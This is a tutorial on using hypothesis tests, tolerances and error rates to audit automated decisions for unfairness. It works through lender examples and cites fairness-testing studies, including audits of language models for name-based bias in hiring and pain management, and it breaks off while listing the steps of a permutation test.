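# Testing for unfairness by comparing distributions: hypothesis tests, tolerances and error rates

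## From a fairness question to a statistical test

Research on algorithmic fairness examines whether automated decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and bail, disadvantage some groups without good reason. The groups are defined by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which outcomes should not unfairly depend. An auditor usually takes a record of past decisions, calculates some rate for each group and compares the rates. But the record covers only some of the people the system has judged or will judge, so the difference in the record may be larger or smaller than the difference across all of them. Auditors use statistical tests to account for this uncertainty.

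Suppose a lender's system has approved 300 of 500 applicants in group A and 270 of 500 in group B. The approval rates are 60% and 54%, so the observed gap is 6 percentage points. The disparity, by contrast, is the true difference in approval rates over everyone who might apply, which nobody observes directly. Another thousand applicants from the same population might have produced a gap of 2 points, or 10, without any change to the system.

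Many audits ignore sampling error and flag any group whose observed gap exceeds a fixed cut-off, such as ten points or the four-fifths rule from US employment enforcement. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) objects that a fixed threshold treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. Observed rates vary much more in small groups. If a system approves 60% of a group in the long run, the rate among 10 of its members will typically be off by about 15 points, and the rate among 10,000 by about half a point.

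They also showed the consequences on two standard datasets, one of US criminal defendants and one of incomes from the US census, which they split at random into training and test data 20 times. For one small group of defendants, a ten-point threshold gave a violation in roughly half of the splits, so the result depended on how the data happened to be split. For one large group in the census data, the gap stayed under the threshold even though it was too large to be explained by sampling. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes these two failures as false alarms in small groups and missed detections in large ones. Lo, Datta and Salami (2024) similarly point out in *Bringing practical statistical science to AI and predictive model fairness testing* that when a system barely meets or barely misses a criterion on a modest sample, it is often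 unclear whether it should pass or fail.

### Three criteria, and why they collide

Before testing, the auditor has to decide which rates should be equal. A favourable decision (here, approval) is written D = 1, a person who merits it (here, someone who would repay) has Y = 1, and G is the person's group. The probability of approval for a member of group A is then P(D = 1 | G = A).

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group:

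P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, looks only at people who merit the favourable decision and requires that they receive it at the same rate in every group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity turns the condition round. Among people given the same prediction, the share for whom it comes true must be the same in every group. For the lender's approvals this means equal repayment rates:

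P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

All three are equalities between probabilities in a population. Hardt and colleagues assumed that the joint distribution of decisions, groups and outcomes was known. They set sampling error aside because, they argued, anyone with reasonably balanced data can estimate so few quantities very accurately. That assumption is fair when defining a criterion, but an auditor with 500 applicants per group can't rely on it.

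The criteria also differ in what counts as fair. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can satisfy statistical parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Statistical parity also rules out a perfect predictor of repayment whenever the groups repay at different rates. Equal opportunity avoids both problems, but to check it the auditor must know who would have repaid, and lenders rarely know this about applicants they rejected.

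Suppose, for the sake of the example, that the lender did know, and that 350 of the 500 applicants in group A and 315 of the 500 in group B would repay. These shares, 70% and 63%, are the base rates. The figures could then look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 350 | 315 |
| Approved | 300 | 270 |
| Approved and would repay | 270 | 243 |
| Approval rate (statistical parity) | 60% | 54% |
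| Approval rate among those who would repay (equal opportunity) | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Repayment rate among the approved (predictive parity) | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate among those who would not repay | 20% | 14.6% |

On these figures the lender misses statistical parity by 6 points and meets the other two criteria exactly. Some such conflict is unavoidable. There are two ways to work out the share of a group that is both approved and would repay, and they must agree:

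approval rate × repayment rate among the approved = base rate × approval rate among those who would repay

If all three criteria hold, three of these four quantities are the same in both groups, so the fourth, the base rate, must be too. The only exception is a lender that approves nobody who would repay. Otherwise, if base rates differ, at least one criterion fails.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a closely related conflict, between predictive parity and equal error rates. The proof rests on one identity:

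FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate and PPV is the share of positive predictions that come true. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome who get the positive prediction, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome who don't get it. If PPV is equal across groups but p is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across groups. In the last row of the table, for example, the lender approves 20% of the bad risks in group A and 14.6% of those in group B.

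Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a score that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had called it biased against Black defendants because its error rates differed by race, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the facts. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have some imbalance in its error rates. Testing one criterion therefore doesn't show whether a score meets the others, and no amount of data can determine which criterion to use, since fairness, as Chouldechova stresses, is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

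### Testing for a gap of zero

Suppose the auditor chooses statistical parity. The test begins with a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data give strong enough evidence against it. In the simplest version, the null hypothesis is that the disparity is exactly zero. Ferrara and colleagues define a system as violating statistical parity for a group when a test rejects this hypothesis.

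Next comes a test statistic, a number computed from the samples that measures how far they depart from the null hypothesis. For two approval rates the usual choice is the observed gap divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error that sampling adds to the gap:

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.54 × 0.46/500) ≈ 0.031

z = 0.06/0.031 ≈ 1.92

(The division uses the unrounded standard error, 0.03125.) If the true disparity is zero, z for samples of this size very nearly follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The auditor uses that curve to find the p-value, which is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions hold. The two-sided p-value, which counts gaps in either direction, is about 0.055. So a lender with no disparity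 would show a gap of 6 points or more, in either direction, in about 55 of every 1,000 samples like this one.

Whether a p-value of 0.055 is small enough depends on the significance level, α, which is the highest accepted probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The auditor sets α before the test, customarily at 0.05. The lender passes because 0.055 is above that level, but with one more approval in group A, 301 instead of 300, the p-value would have been just below 0.05 and the lender would have failed.

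A confidence interval shows more clearly how much the auditor knows. At a confidence level of 95%, or 1 − α, it extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, here from −0.1 to 12.1 points. Zero lies just inside the interval, which is the same result as the failure to reject. But a disparity of 12 points against group B is about as compatible with the data as no disparity.

The auditor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is declaring a violation when the true disparity is acceptable, and a missed violation is failing to declare one when the true disparity is unacceptable. In statistics, rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. In the zero-gap test, false alarms are Type I errors and missed violations are Type II errors, so α caps the rate of false alarms. If the null hypothesis were that the system is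 unfair, α would cap the rate of missed violations instead.

Nothing so far limits how often the zero-gap test misses a real violation. That depends on the test's power, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a given departure from it is real. If the lender's true disparity is 6 points, a test on 500 applicants per group has a power of about 48%, so it would miss the disparity slightly more often than not.

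### What a p-value is not

The p-value of 0.055 does not mean that there is a 5.5% chance the lender is fair. The calculation assumes that the disparity is zero, so its result can't be the probability that the disparity is zero. To get that probability, the auditor would have to add something from outside the data, such as an assumption about how common fair lenders are. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value is neither the probability that a hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data.

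Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this misreading in every group, including students, clinicians and people who teach statistical methods. They attribute it partly to history. Ronald Fisher used the p-value to weigh the evidence in a particular dataset, whereas Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule that would limit errors over many repetitions, and α belongs to their rule. Routine practice merges the two approaches, so people read a single p-value as if it were an error rate. People misread confidence intervals in much the same way. The 95% is how often the procedure produces intervals that contain the true value over repeated samples, not the probability that this lender's disparity lies between −0.1 and 12.1 points.

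A p-value above 0.05 does not show that decisions are fair, either. Wasserstein and Lazar warn that a relatively large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. For the lender, a disparity of 6 points fits the data better than a disparity of zero.

Probably the most damaging mistake in fairness work is to read the p-value as a measure of how large the disparity is. Suppose the auditor gets a bigger record, with 3,000 approvals out of 5,000 in group A and 2,700 out of 5,000 in group B. The rates are still 60% and 54%. The standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size, falls to about one percentage point, z rises to about 6.1, and the p-value drops to roughly one in a billion. The confidence interval now runs from about 4 to 8 percentage points. The result has changed from non-significant to significant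 because the auditor has more data on the same lender, not because the disparity has grown.

With enough data, even a trivial gap will fail the test. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) simulated an online pricing scheme that gave discounts to shoppers who lived near a competitor's store, and compared shoppers with incomes below and above $50,000. Among 494,436 simulated shoppers, 6.1% of the poorer group and 5.7% of the richer group got the high price. The p-value was about 3 in 10 billion, smaller than the lender's on the larger record, although the gap was only about 0.4 percentage points instead of six. *FairTest* describes the disparate impact at national level as nearly zero. Ranking the two cases by p-value would therefore make the smaller gap look more serious.

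### How the tests reached machine learning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, trace questions about fair measurement to the late 1960s, when psychometricians began to examine educational tests for bias. They find that 89% of the publications on testing software for fairness date from 2019 or later. FairTest, an early attempt to bring significance testing to the problem, searches a population for subgroups in which a sensitive attribute is associated with an output. It reports p-values and confidence intervals for these associations and corrects for the number of subgroups it has tried. Two years later, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, presented Themis, a tool that generates artificial inputs, such as loan applications, and can change only the sensitive attribute to see whether the decision changes. Themis estimates how often the decision changes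 and keeps sampling until the margin of error falls below a limit set by the user.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, found no earlier literature on statistically testing whether a model is fair, apart from FairTest, and showed that FairTest's method for small samples can reject too often. The method is a permutation test, which shuffles one of two variables many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result as extreme as the real data. In a simulation where the sensitive attribute was uncorrelated with the model's errors, a test at the 5% level should have rejected about 5% of the time, but FairTest's rejected 75% of the time. Shuffling breaks every kind of dependence between two variables, and in the simulation the size of the errors depended on the attribute even though the correlation was zero. The test was valid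 for the null hypothesis of complete independence, but its users wanted to test only for zero correlation. Dividing the statistic by an estimate of its standard error lowered the rejection rate to 4.3%.

### Five choices

FairTest's trouble came from a statistic that did not suit the null hypothesis, and an auditor can make that kind of mistake without noticing, because most software fills in the choices by default. There are five of them. In the lender's case they came out as follows:

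1. The samples are past applicants from group A and from group B. The auditor could instead have compared the same applications with the sensitive attribute changed, as Themis does.

2. The statistic is the gap in approval rates over its standard error. It would not register a lender that approved both groups equally often and charged one of them more.

3. The tolerance, written ε, is the largest disparity that counts as acceptable, fixed before anyone sees the data. Here it is zero, and that is why half a point can fail a system given half a million records.

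4. The null hypothesis is that the disparity is within the tolerance, so unfairness must be proved and a thin record favours the lender. An auditor who wanted the lender to prove its fairness would start from the opposite claim.

5. The error rates are 5% for a false alarm and, with 500 applicants per group, about 52% for missing a disparity of 6 points. The auditor chose the first figure. The second came with the sample size.

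## Which two samples to compare

The lender's 6-point gap came from comparing the two groups as recorded. A test could instead compare each application with a copy in which the group is changed, or compare only applicants with similar finances. These comparisons can give different results for the same lender, and rejecting the null hypothesis supports a different claim in each.

Suppose the system never sees which group an applicant belongs to. It goes mainly by income, and whatever else it uses is unrelated to the group. Its 1,000 decisions might then break down like this:

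| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 240 of 300 (80%) | 192 of 240 (80%) |
| Lower income | 60 of 200 (30%) | 78 of 260 (30%) |
| All applicants | 300 of 500 (60%) | 270 of 500 (54%) |

With enough records, a test on the bottom row would reject equality, but a test within the income bands would find no gap. Changing an applicant's group could not change a decision, because the system has no access to the applicant's group.

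### The groups as they are

The null hypothesis for the bottom row is statistical parity, P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). If the auditor rejects it, they can conclude that the system approves the two groups at different rates in the population the record represents, but not that the system responds to group membership. In the table, the whole gap comes from income, since 60% of group A but only 48% of group B are in the higher band.

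Two groups can have equal approval rates even when group membership affects the decisions. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of loan software that approves every green applicant and no purple applicants in Europe, and does the reverse in Asia. If half of each group lives on each continent, both groups have an approval rate of 50%, even though colour determined every decision within each continent.

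### Groups made comparable

To take income out of the comparison, the auditor can compare approval rates among people who are alike in it. Let X stand for the factors that the auditor accepts as legitimate grounds for a decision. The null hypothesis is now

P(D = 1 | G = A, X = x) = P(D = 1 | G = B, X = x) for every value x

A rejection means that people from the two groups who are alike in X still have different chances of approval. Differences in X therefore can't be the whole explanation. A factor missing from X, such as existing debts, could still account for the gap, so the test doesn't show that the group itself made the difference. Equal opportunity is a comparison of this kind in which X is whether the person would repay, and it includes only people who would.

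Conditioning on a supposedly "legitimate" factor can hide discrimination if the factor is itself biased. Suppose the table used a credit grade, strong or weak, assigned by the lender's own staff, instead of income. The figures stay the same: 300 strong applicants in group A, 240 in group B, and equal approval rates within each grade. Suppose also that staff mark group B down, and that 60 of its weak applicants would have been graded strong had they belonged to group A. Each of them lost 50 percentage points of approval chance, for a total of 30 approvals out of 500, which is the entire 6-point gap. Discrimination then explains the whole disparity, but conditioning on the grade hides it.

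The numbers in the table are identical under both stories, so the auditor can't tell them apart with any statistic computed from it and has to know how the factor came about. Income is a harder case than the grade, because unfair pay elsewhere may have lowered it without the lender doing anything. Choosing X means deciding, before any testing begins, whether the lender should answer for that.

Matching people on every factor is also difficult in practice. Ten yes-or-no factors divide applicants into 1,024 cells, which leaves about one applicant per cell in a record of 1,000. Auditors therefore often match people on a single number, the propensity score, which here is the probability of belonging to group B given X. Among people with the same score, the two groups have the same mix of factors on average.

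Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, used matching to choose which test records a fairness audit should rely on. They trained models on 70% of each of six datasets, covering income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing, heart disease and medical care, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. When they compared men and women in the US census data, only 19% of the test records were matched. The gap in favourable predictions was 19 percentage points across all the test records and zero among the matched ones. The gap among matched records was zero in all eight combinations of dataset and attribute. Peng and colleagues take this to mean that the model does not discriminate against the matched people.

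That conclusion doesn't follow. The algorithm printed in the paper fits its "propensity" score to the outcome, such as an income above $50,000, rather than to group membership. It therefore matches men and women with similar predicted outcomes. Another model trained on the same data will mostly make the same prediction for both, so the zero gap is largely built in. This matching does not force error rates to agree, and the average gap in error rates rose in three of the eight combinations. Even with a proper propensity score, a result for 19% of the records would not show what happens to the 81% without a match, who may be the people for whom the attribute matters most.

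### The same application with the attribute changed

If the auditor can run the system, there is no need to look for similar people. Write D(x, A) for the decision on application x when its group entry reads A, and D(x, B) for the decision on the same application when the entry reads B. This is often called a flip test, and it has two null hypotheses that are easy to confuse:

P(D(X, A) = 1) = P(D(X, B) = 1)

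P(D(X, A) ≠ D(X, B)) = 0

The first hypothesis is that changing the group entry leaves the overall approval rate the same. *Testing for Causal Fairness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extends this hypothesis to whole output distributions and adds a tolerance. The second hypothesis is that the change alters nobody's decision. Because the two runs differ only in the group entry, rejecting either hypothesis supports the claim that the attribute produces the difference, which the other designs cannot support.

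That claim covers only the attribute as the auditor changed it. A person who had grown up in the other group might have had different schooling, a different job and a different address, but the flip test leaves all of these unchanged. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Instability Floors* about their own method, which replaces a one-line description of a patient. The method tests whether changing those words affects the output. Testing how the output would differ if the patient had actually belonged to the other group would require a causal model of everything else that the attribute affects.

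The limitation matters most when the system never sees the attribute, because such a system passes every flip test automatically. The lender in the table is an example. If "higher income" were replaced with "works full time", group B were women, and working part time barely predicted whether someone repays, the approval figures would stay the same, but the lender would be turning women away for something that mostly tracks their sex. An input that carries information about a sensitive attribute in this way is called a proxy. To find a proxy's effect, an auditor has to compare groups again, or change the proxy itself and ask whether its influence on the decision is justified.

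Proxies are hard to remove. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, changing only a closing section about community work and interests. The declared language was English in every version. Nine language models (text generators like the one behind ChatGPT) were then asked to identify the applicant's ethnic and cultural background, and they recovered the intended one 76% of the time. They always succeeded when the hints were explicit, and succeeded 9% to 69% of the time when the hints were faintest. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender was still easy to recover from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, because a small, stable set of word choices revealed it. Ethnicity was only weakly recoverable.

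But a model may be able to infer an attribute without using it. When Chen and Xiao had the models score the same résumés for a job, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Their shortlisting test was less informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone. Testing whether the attribute can be recovered can therefore show that a proxy is available, but only a test on the decisions can show that it has an effect.

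### When the changes cancel out

Suppose a different lender does use the group entry, and the auditor runs 1,000 applications through its system twice. Reading B instead of A costs 50 applicants their approval and wins approval for 50 others:

| | Approved as B | Rejected as B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as A | 520 | 50 |
| Rejected as A | 50 | 380 |

The system approves 570 applications when the attribute is listed as A and 570 when it is listed as B. The approval rate determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no decision, so the two output distributions are identical. No test that compares them can reject the hypothesis that they are equal, even though 100 decisions depended on the attribute.

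To catch this, the auditor has to pair the two decisions on each application and count the pairs that differ. The decision changed for 10% of applications, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 12%. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, a single change refutes the hypothesis that nobody's decision depends on the group.

Pairing the data isn't sufficient in itself. The usual test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs that differ and checks whether one direction is more common than the other. With b changes one way and c the other, its statistic (with a small correction for whole-number counts) is

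(|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

For 50 and 50 the statistic is 0.01, about as far from rejection as possible. McNemar's test is a paired test of the first null hypothesis above, equal approval rates, while the count of changes is a test of the second.

Galhotra and colleagues tested a decision tree trained to give men and women favourable predictions at similar rates. Its output still changed for more than 11% of individuals when they altered only the gender entry. Across the systems they tested, the share of people affected by such a change was up to 21 times the gap between groups in favourable prediction rates.

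*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), an audit of hiring decisions, has the same pattern at a much larger scale. The audit used about 6,000 real US job postings, with four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen language models answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen for each applicant, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four had no significant gap.

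GPT-5.4-mini was one of those four. In 871 pairs its answer was yes only for the White name, and in 904 only for the Black name, so the gap was 0.14 points, far from significant under McNemar's test. But the two names got different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%. Gemma-4-31B had a significant gap of 0.67 points but gave different answers in only 547 pairs, or 2.3%. Gemma therefore looks worse by the gap, but GPT-5.4-mini's decision differed between the two names about three times as often.

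Race may not explain all 1,775 differences. Each pair used particular names, and a name may affect a model's answer for reasons unrelated to race. The model might also have given two different answers to the same application, and Gao and colleagues did not run identical applications twice to measure how often this happens.

### Systems that change their answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so each prompt has a distribution of possible outputs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that two outputs, one from before a change to the prompt and one from after, may therefore differ even if the change had no effect. They compare a sample of outputs from before the change with a sample from after it.

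The random variation can be large. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a language model sixteen invented patient cases and recorded six yes-or-no decisions on each, such as whether to admit the patient. They ran each case ten times with identical wording. Two runs of the same case differed on a decision 8.7% of the time, and across six models this rate, which they call the instability floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Temperature is the setting that controls a model's randomness. Setting it to zero removed the differences in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but a model they accessed over the internet still gave different decisions in 2.3% of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had relied on a temperature of zero to make answers repeatable.

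For such a system the strict null hypothesis can no longer be that no answer ever changes. Let p be the probability of a yes when the prompt reads A, and q the probability when it reads B. The hypothesis becomes p = q for every prompt. One run of each version will disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

while two runs of the A version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the B version with probability 2q(1 − q). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that these fit together exactly:

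disagreement between versions = average disagreement within versions + (q − p)²

Squaring the difference makes real effects look small. Suppose a prompt gets a yes 60% of the time as version A and 70% as version B. Two runs of the same version give different answers 48% of the time for A and 42% for B, an average of 45%. A run of A and a run of B differ 46% of the time, so a 10-point effect adds only one point. An auditor who measured the floor only on version A would compare 46% with 48% and see no sign of an effect. A rate of changed answers below the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness.

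If the effect is probably in the same direction for every prompt, an auditor can test the average difference. This test is much more sensitive, because a 10-point shift in every prompt remains a 10-point shift in the average. It needs only one run of each version per prompt. If effects may cancel out across prompts, the auditor needs several runs of both versions of every prompt to test whether runs disagree more between versions than within them. Shuffling the labels A and B among the runs of each prompt shows how large that excess would be by chance. In the example with 50 gains and 50 losses, the excess would be 10 points. If the attribute instead shifted every prompt by 10 points, up in half of them and down in the other half, the excess would be only 1 point, and detecting it would take many runs.

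Young and Matthews (2026) applied several of these ideas in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They presented 56 cases to 17 language models in 24 configurations and collected 58,080 responses. Each patient was a man or a woman and was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, which the prompt either stated or implied through a name. The researchers compared each version with the White male version of the same case, using the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) where the model allowed it. For the test, they averaged the differences within each case, then randomly flipped the signs of these averages to see what would happen if neither direction were favoured.

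None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Six were significant when the correction covered only the comparisons within a single configuration, and in all six a Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioid treatment. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer about half a percentage point more often than rerunning the prompt with a new seed. These results are reassuring about consistent bias, but less so about effects that cancel out. For a yes-or-no answer, shifts of about 7 percentage points in the probability of a yes, in either direction, would be enough to produce that half-point difference.

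Repeated runs also do not replace a variety of cases. Young and Matthews wrote six of the cases themselves. With six averages, there are only 64 ways to assign the signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, however many responses they collect. The other 50 cases, from an existing collection by clinicians, provided most of the evidence.

### What exactly was swapped

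An auditor cannot change "race" in a prompt, only some words that suggest it. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the choice of words matters. In 14.8 million prompts, users asked three models for advice on health, salaries or the law. The prompts signalled race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. They measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. These shifts had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same kind of cue, but only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race. GPT-5.2's legal advice was more favourable to Black users with some cues and less favourable with others. A rejection based on names may therefore not carry over to users whose race the model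 infers from their dialect.

Using a single name to represent a group can also mislead. In the study by Young and Matthews, the model Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, who were named Greg Baker or Todd Walsh. On a scale of 0 to 10, the other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only reference name, a quirk of that name would have looked like a difference between groups.

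The result also depends on which answers the models are allowed to give. Chen and Xiao had models choose between pairs of résumés. When the models had to pick a winner, they tended strongly to pick whichever résumé came first, and in one comparison résumés with a minority background appeared only 0.39 times as likely to be selected as those with an Anglo background. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

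### Faults in the samples

A design meant to hold everything else equal can fail to do so. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models about job applications, loans and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. But in a side experiment with reworded instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and those with White names 3.43. This gap arose because the schedule that assigned the names had put the Black names on weaker applications, which had also scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When they compared the names on the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from 0.32 standard deviations to 0.01.

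A more common fault is that the audit data differ from the population the system serves. In the example of green and purple applicants, the gap is zero if half of each group lives in Europe. If the real customers are 80% European in both groups, the software lends to 80% of green applicants and 20% of purple ones. Galhotra and colleagues note that software that discriminates may show no sign of it on a particular set of customers, and that fair software may appear to discriminate, for instance when the customers from one group are poor and those from the other are rich. On the census data, Peng and colleagues' model had a gap between the sexes of 19 points in the original test set, 16 when they balanced the numbers of men and women, and 11 when they balanced high and low incomes. A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in drawing from the population sampled, so a bigger sample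 from the wrong population just narrows the interval around the wrong value.

For comparisons between groups, the auditor also has to know who belongs to which group. Lenders and employers often hold no record of race, so auditors infer it from names or addresses. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, they blur the groups together and shrink the gap:

expected gap = (a + b − 1) × disparity

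where a is the share of people labelled A who really belong to group A, and b the corresponding share for group B. If both are 85%, a true disparity of 6 points appears as 4.2, and the auditor needs about twice as many applicants to detect it with the same power.

Mistakes in group labels that are related to the decisions can widen the gap instead. In the earlier example of the lender that decides by income, the auditor might infer each applicant's group from their neighbourhood. If 100 of the higher-income applicants in group B live in areas where most people belong to group A, the auditor will count them, and their 80 approvals, in group A. The approval rates become 380 of 600 for group A and 190 of 400 for group B, and the gap grows from 6 points to almost 16.

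## Test statistics for gaps in rates and averages

Once an auditor has two sound samples, the next choice is a test statistic. When the disparity is a single number, such as a gap between two approval rates or two average interest rates, the usual statistic is the observed gap divided by its standard error. For the lender this gave z = 1.92. The general form, for any average, is

z = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

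where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations within the groups and n_A and n_B are the group sizes. An approval rate is an average of ones and zeros, for which s² is rate × (1 − rate). The formula assumes that the two samples are independent, so it doesn't suit the same applications run twice through a deterministic algorithm.

Some software puts the overall approval rate, 57%, into both terms, because under the null hypothesis the groups share one rate. This barely changes the lender's result (z = 1.916 instead of 1.920). But pooling makes no sense for a confidence interval, which has to allow for gaps other than zero.

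Checking whether the separate confidence intervals for two groups' rates overlap can miss a gap that a direct test would detect. Aigner, del Ángel and Wiles (2024) give this warning in *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*, their review of the statistics used in US housing discrimination cases. At the lender's rates and sample sizes, the direct test rejects equal rates once the gap reaches about 6.1 points, but the separate 95% intervals still overlap until it reaches about 8.7.

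### Ratios of rates

US discrimination law often uses a ratio instead. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection procedure is suspect if the disadvantaged group's selection rate is less than 80% of the advantaged group's. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives the example of a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of White applicants. The ratio is 74%, so the procedure fails. The lender passes because its ratio is 54/60, or 90%.

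To put a confidence interval around a ratio r, auditors usually work with its natural logarithm:

standard error of ln r = √((1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the approval rates, so n_A p_A is the number of approvals in group A. For the lender, the standard error is √(0.40/300 + 0.46/270) ≈ 0.055. The logarithm of 0.90 is −0.105, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give −0.213 to 0.003. Exponentiating these limits gives an interval for the ratio from 0.81 to just over 1.00.

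The logarithm is used because the ratio is asymmetric. Group B's disadvantage is confined to values between 0 and 1, while its advantage can be any value above 1. As a result, an interval calculated directly on the ratio can lead to different conclusions depending on which group's rate is the denominator. For the lender, dividing group B's rate by group A's gives an interval from 0.803 to 0.997, which excludes equality. Dividing group A's rate by group B's gives a ratio of 1.11 and an interval from 0.99 to 1.23, which includes equality. On the log scale, swapping the groups only changes the sign, so the conclusion stays the same.

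Aigner and colleagues nevertheless prefer the direct interval except in samples of about 50 or fewer, where they found it erratic. They compared the methods on household incomes in the 50 US states, using 1,500 combinations of state, income range and significance level. The log-ratio method contradicted the test of the difference in 21 combinations, all with samples of 10 to 52, and the direct method never contradicted it. They also like the direct interval because its lower limit is always more cautious than the log-ratio interval's. This is an advantage for their ratios, which exceed 1 when the protected group does worse. For a ratio of approval rates, the upper limit matters instead, and the direct method's upper limit is less cautious, as the lender's 0.997 shows.

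Differences and ratios can disagree badly about how large a disparity is when rates are low. Suppose the lender also offers a premium loan that few applicants get:

| | Ordinary loan | Premium loan |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 300 of 500 (60%) | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Approved in group B | 270 of 500 (54%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Gap, with 95% interval | 6 points (−0.1 to 12.1) | 2 points (−0.1 to 4.1) |
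| Ratio of approval rates, with 95% interval | 0.90 (0.81 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.24 to 1.06) |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1.15 | 1.02 |

The ordinary loan has the larger gap, but the premium loan has a much lower ratio of approval rates and fails the four-fifths rule. The premium loan looks almost equal if the auditor instead compares rejection rates, which are 98% and 96%. Their ratio is about 1.02, well below the usual cut-off of 1.25. Aigner and colleagues point out that the ratio of rejection rates is not the reciprocal of the ratio of selection rates, even though 1.25 is the reciprocal of 0.80.

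The gap measures how many people lose out, which is 6 in every 100 applicants from group B for the ordinary loan and 2 in every 100 for the premium one. The ratio measures how much worse an individual's chances are. US Labor Department guidelines from 2020, which Aigner and colleagues describe, use both to judge whether a hiring disparity matters in practice. The two measures would give opposite results for a hiring process with the premium loan's figures, because a finding of discrimination is "very likely" at a ratio below 0.7 and "unlikely" at a gap of 2 points or less.

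None of this affects a test for zero disparity, because the gap is zero exactly when the ratio is 1. Dividing the log ratio by its standard error gives 1.91 for the ordinary loan (ignoring the sign) and 1.81 for the premium loan, compared with 1.92 and 1.86 for the gap. The choice between gap and ratio matters when the auditor allows some disparity, because a 5-point tolerance on the gap and a 20% tolerance on the ratio define different hypotheses.

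### Shuffling the labels

So far the p-values have come from a bell curve, which is an approximation. A permutation test builds the comparison out of the data instead. For the lender, the auditor would:

1. pool the 1,000 decisions, including the 570 approvals;
2. deal out the group labels again at random, 500 of each;
3. recompute the gap in approval rates;
4. repeat this thousands of times and find the share of shuffles with a gap of at least 6 points in either direction.

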